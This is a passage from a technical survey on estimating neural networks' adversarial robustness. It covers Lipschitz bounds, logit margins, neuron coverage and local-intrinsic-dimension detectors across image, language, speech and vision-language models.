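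Attack tests measure vulnerability more directly than geometric quantities do, but repeating one for every live input is usually too slow.

A Lipschitz estimate gives a lower bound on an input's distance to the nearest adversarial example without searching for one. For each other class, it divides the top score's lead by L, the most that this lead can change per unit of distance. No perturbation smaller than the smallest result can change the predicted class.

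L is hard to find. Multiplying together the largest possible stretch of each layer gives a simple upper bound, but it quickly becomes too large to be useful. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 3 give an L of 59,049, so a lead of 5 guarantees safety only up to a distance of about 0.00008. A local estimate based on random samples is usually smaller, but it can miss the steepest point and so gives no guarantee. It can also be slow to compute. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, needed 12 hours on a graphics processor to compute one such estimate, the CLEVER score, for a single network.

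### Logit margins

A classifier's logit margin can serve as a substitute that takes much less computation. It is the difference between the highest and second-highest raw scores, which the classifier computes anyway. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this margin indicates how far an input lies from the decision boundary in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

In the space of features that the last layer receives, the L2 distance to the boundary between classes i and j is exactly

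(score i − score j) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. If the denominator is about the same for every pair of classes, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary in feature space. It also ranks images correctly in pixel space if the earlier layers preserve the order of those distances.

Ngnawé and colleagues checked this on 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They used an attack to search for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, then compared the perturbation's length with the logit margin across all 10,000 test images. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 and was at least 0.68 for 17 of the networks. A correlation of 0.75 means that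 the two measures order about 87% of pairs of images the same way.

For those 17 networks, a threshold on the logit margin that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 also flagged 13% to 33% of the robust ones. For the other two, it flagged more than 80% of the robust images. One of these two had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the highest in the study, so a robust network does not necessarily have informative margins. An operator would have to check the margins against attacks on a sample of images before relying on them. A small extra network trained on 5,000 such measurements raised the rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for one of the two networks and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

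Logit margins cannot rank classifiers by robustness, because rescaling a network's scores changes the margins without changing any of its decisions. Margins are also of little use for networks with standard training, because nearly all images are vulnerable in those networks. But for a suitable robust network, Ngnawé and colleagues used margins to estimate robust accuracy accurately while attacking only a small part of the test set.

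This method flags clean inputs that an attacker could easily alter, whereas LID detectors flag inputs that someone has already altered. The attacked images in the study had small logit margins, but the attack stopped as soon as it crossed the decision boundary, where margins are always small. Ngnawé and colleagues left other crafted inputs and inputs from a different distribution to future research.

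They compared logit margins with attack results but not with codimension, data coverage or the dimension of confident regions. Comparing these measures on the same networks would be practical, since most of the networks they tested came from RobustBench, as did the 18 CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 study of confident regions. A geometric measure would be useful only if it predicted something that the logit margin and a small attack test do not.

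### Coverage in software testing

Software engineers use "coverage" differently, to mean how much of an ordinary program's code their tests execute. By analogy, neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. Finer versions divide each unit's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach. Other versions measure how much of a latent space (the space of a network's internal features) the test inputs fill.

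All of these describe a set of tests, while geometric coverage describes the training data. The closest link between the two is surprise adequacy, which measures how far a test input's activations lie from those of the training data.

High neuron coverage does not imply robustness. The toy classifier that sums all its input coordinates has a single unit, and one clean example of class B activates it. Neuron coverage is then 100%, but a tiny perturbation can still change how the classifier labels some points.

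Dong and colleagues tested whether coverage is correlated with robustness in 100 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained 25 networks and attacked each with three methods. For each method, they retrained the network on the original data plus the resulting adversarial examples, which gave 75 more networks. They then compared eight coverage measures with two robustness measures, the CLEVER score and a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. The correlation was limited, and raising coverage did not help improve robustness. The study predates AutoAttack and did not use robust accuracy as a robustness measure, so it is stronger evidence about Lipschitz-type measures than about resistance to attacks.

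*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarizes other studies that reached similar conclusions. One found no correlation between a test set's coverage and how many of its natural images the network misclassified. Another found that considering neuron coverage when generating tests led to fewer useful test inputs.

### Beyond image classifiers

There is some evidence from language models that LID can separate adversarial inputs from harmless ones. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports an average LID of 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones when each prompt is treated as a single point. Estimates for individual words did not separate the two groups well enough to be useful. The gap is large, but averages alone do not show how many harmless prompts a detector would flag.

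*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) measures LID at each layer of two speech networks, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. It compares adversarial changes with harmless ones of matched strength, which is a useful control because a detector that reacted equally to both would flag any noisy recording.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that describe pictures in words. Attacks did the most damage to the model whose layers almost erase the largest share of directions, and the least damage to the one with the smallest share. Three models are too few to establish a link, and the measure describes a network's weights, so it does not test codimension or data coverage.

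Konz and Mazurowski's study of medical scans, the main detector studies and the work on logit margins all tested research models on fixed datasets, not systems in use. A field test would have to run a detector on live inputs long enough to include ordinary drift in those inputs, add attacks by people who know how the detector works, and count both the attacks it misses and the false alarms staff have to check.
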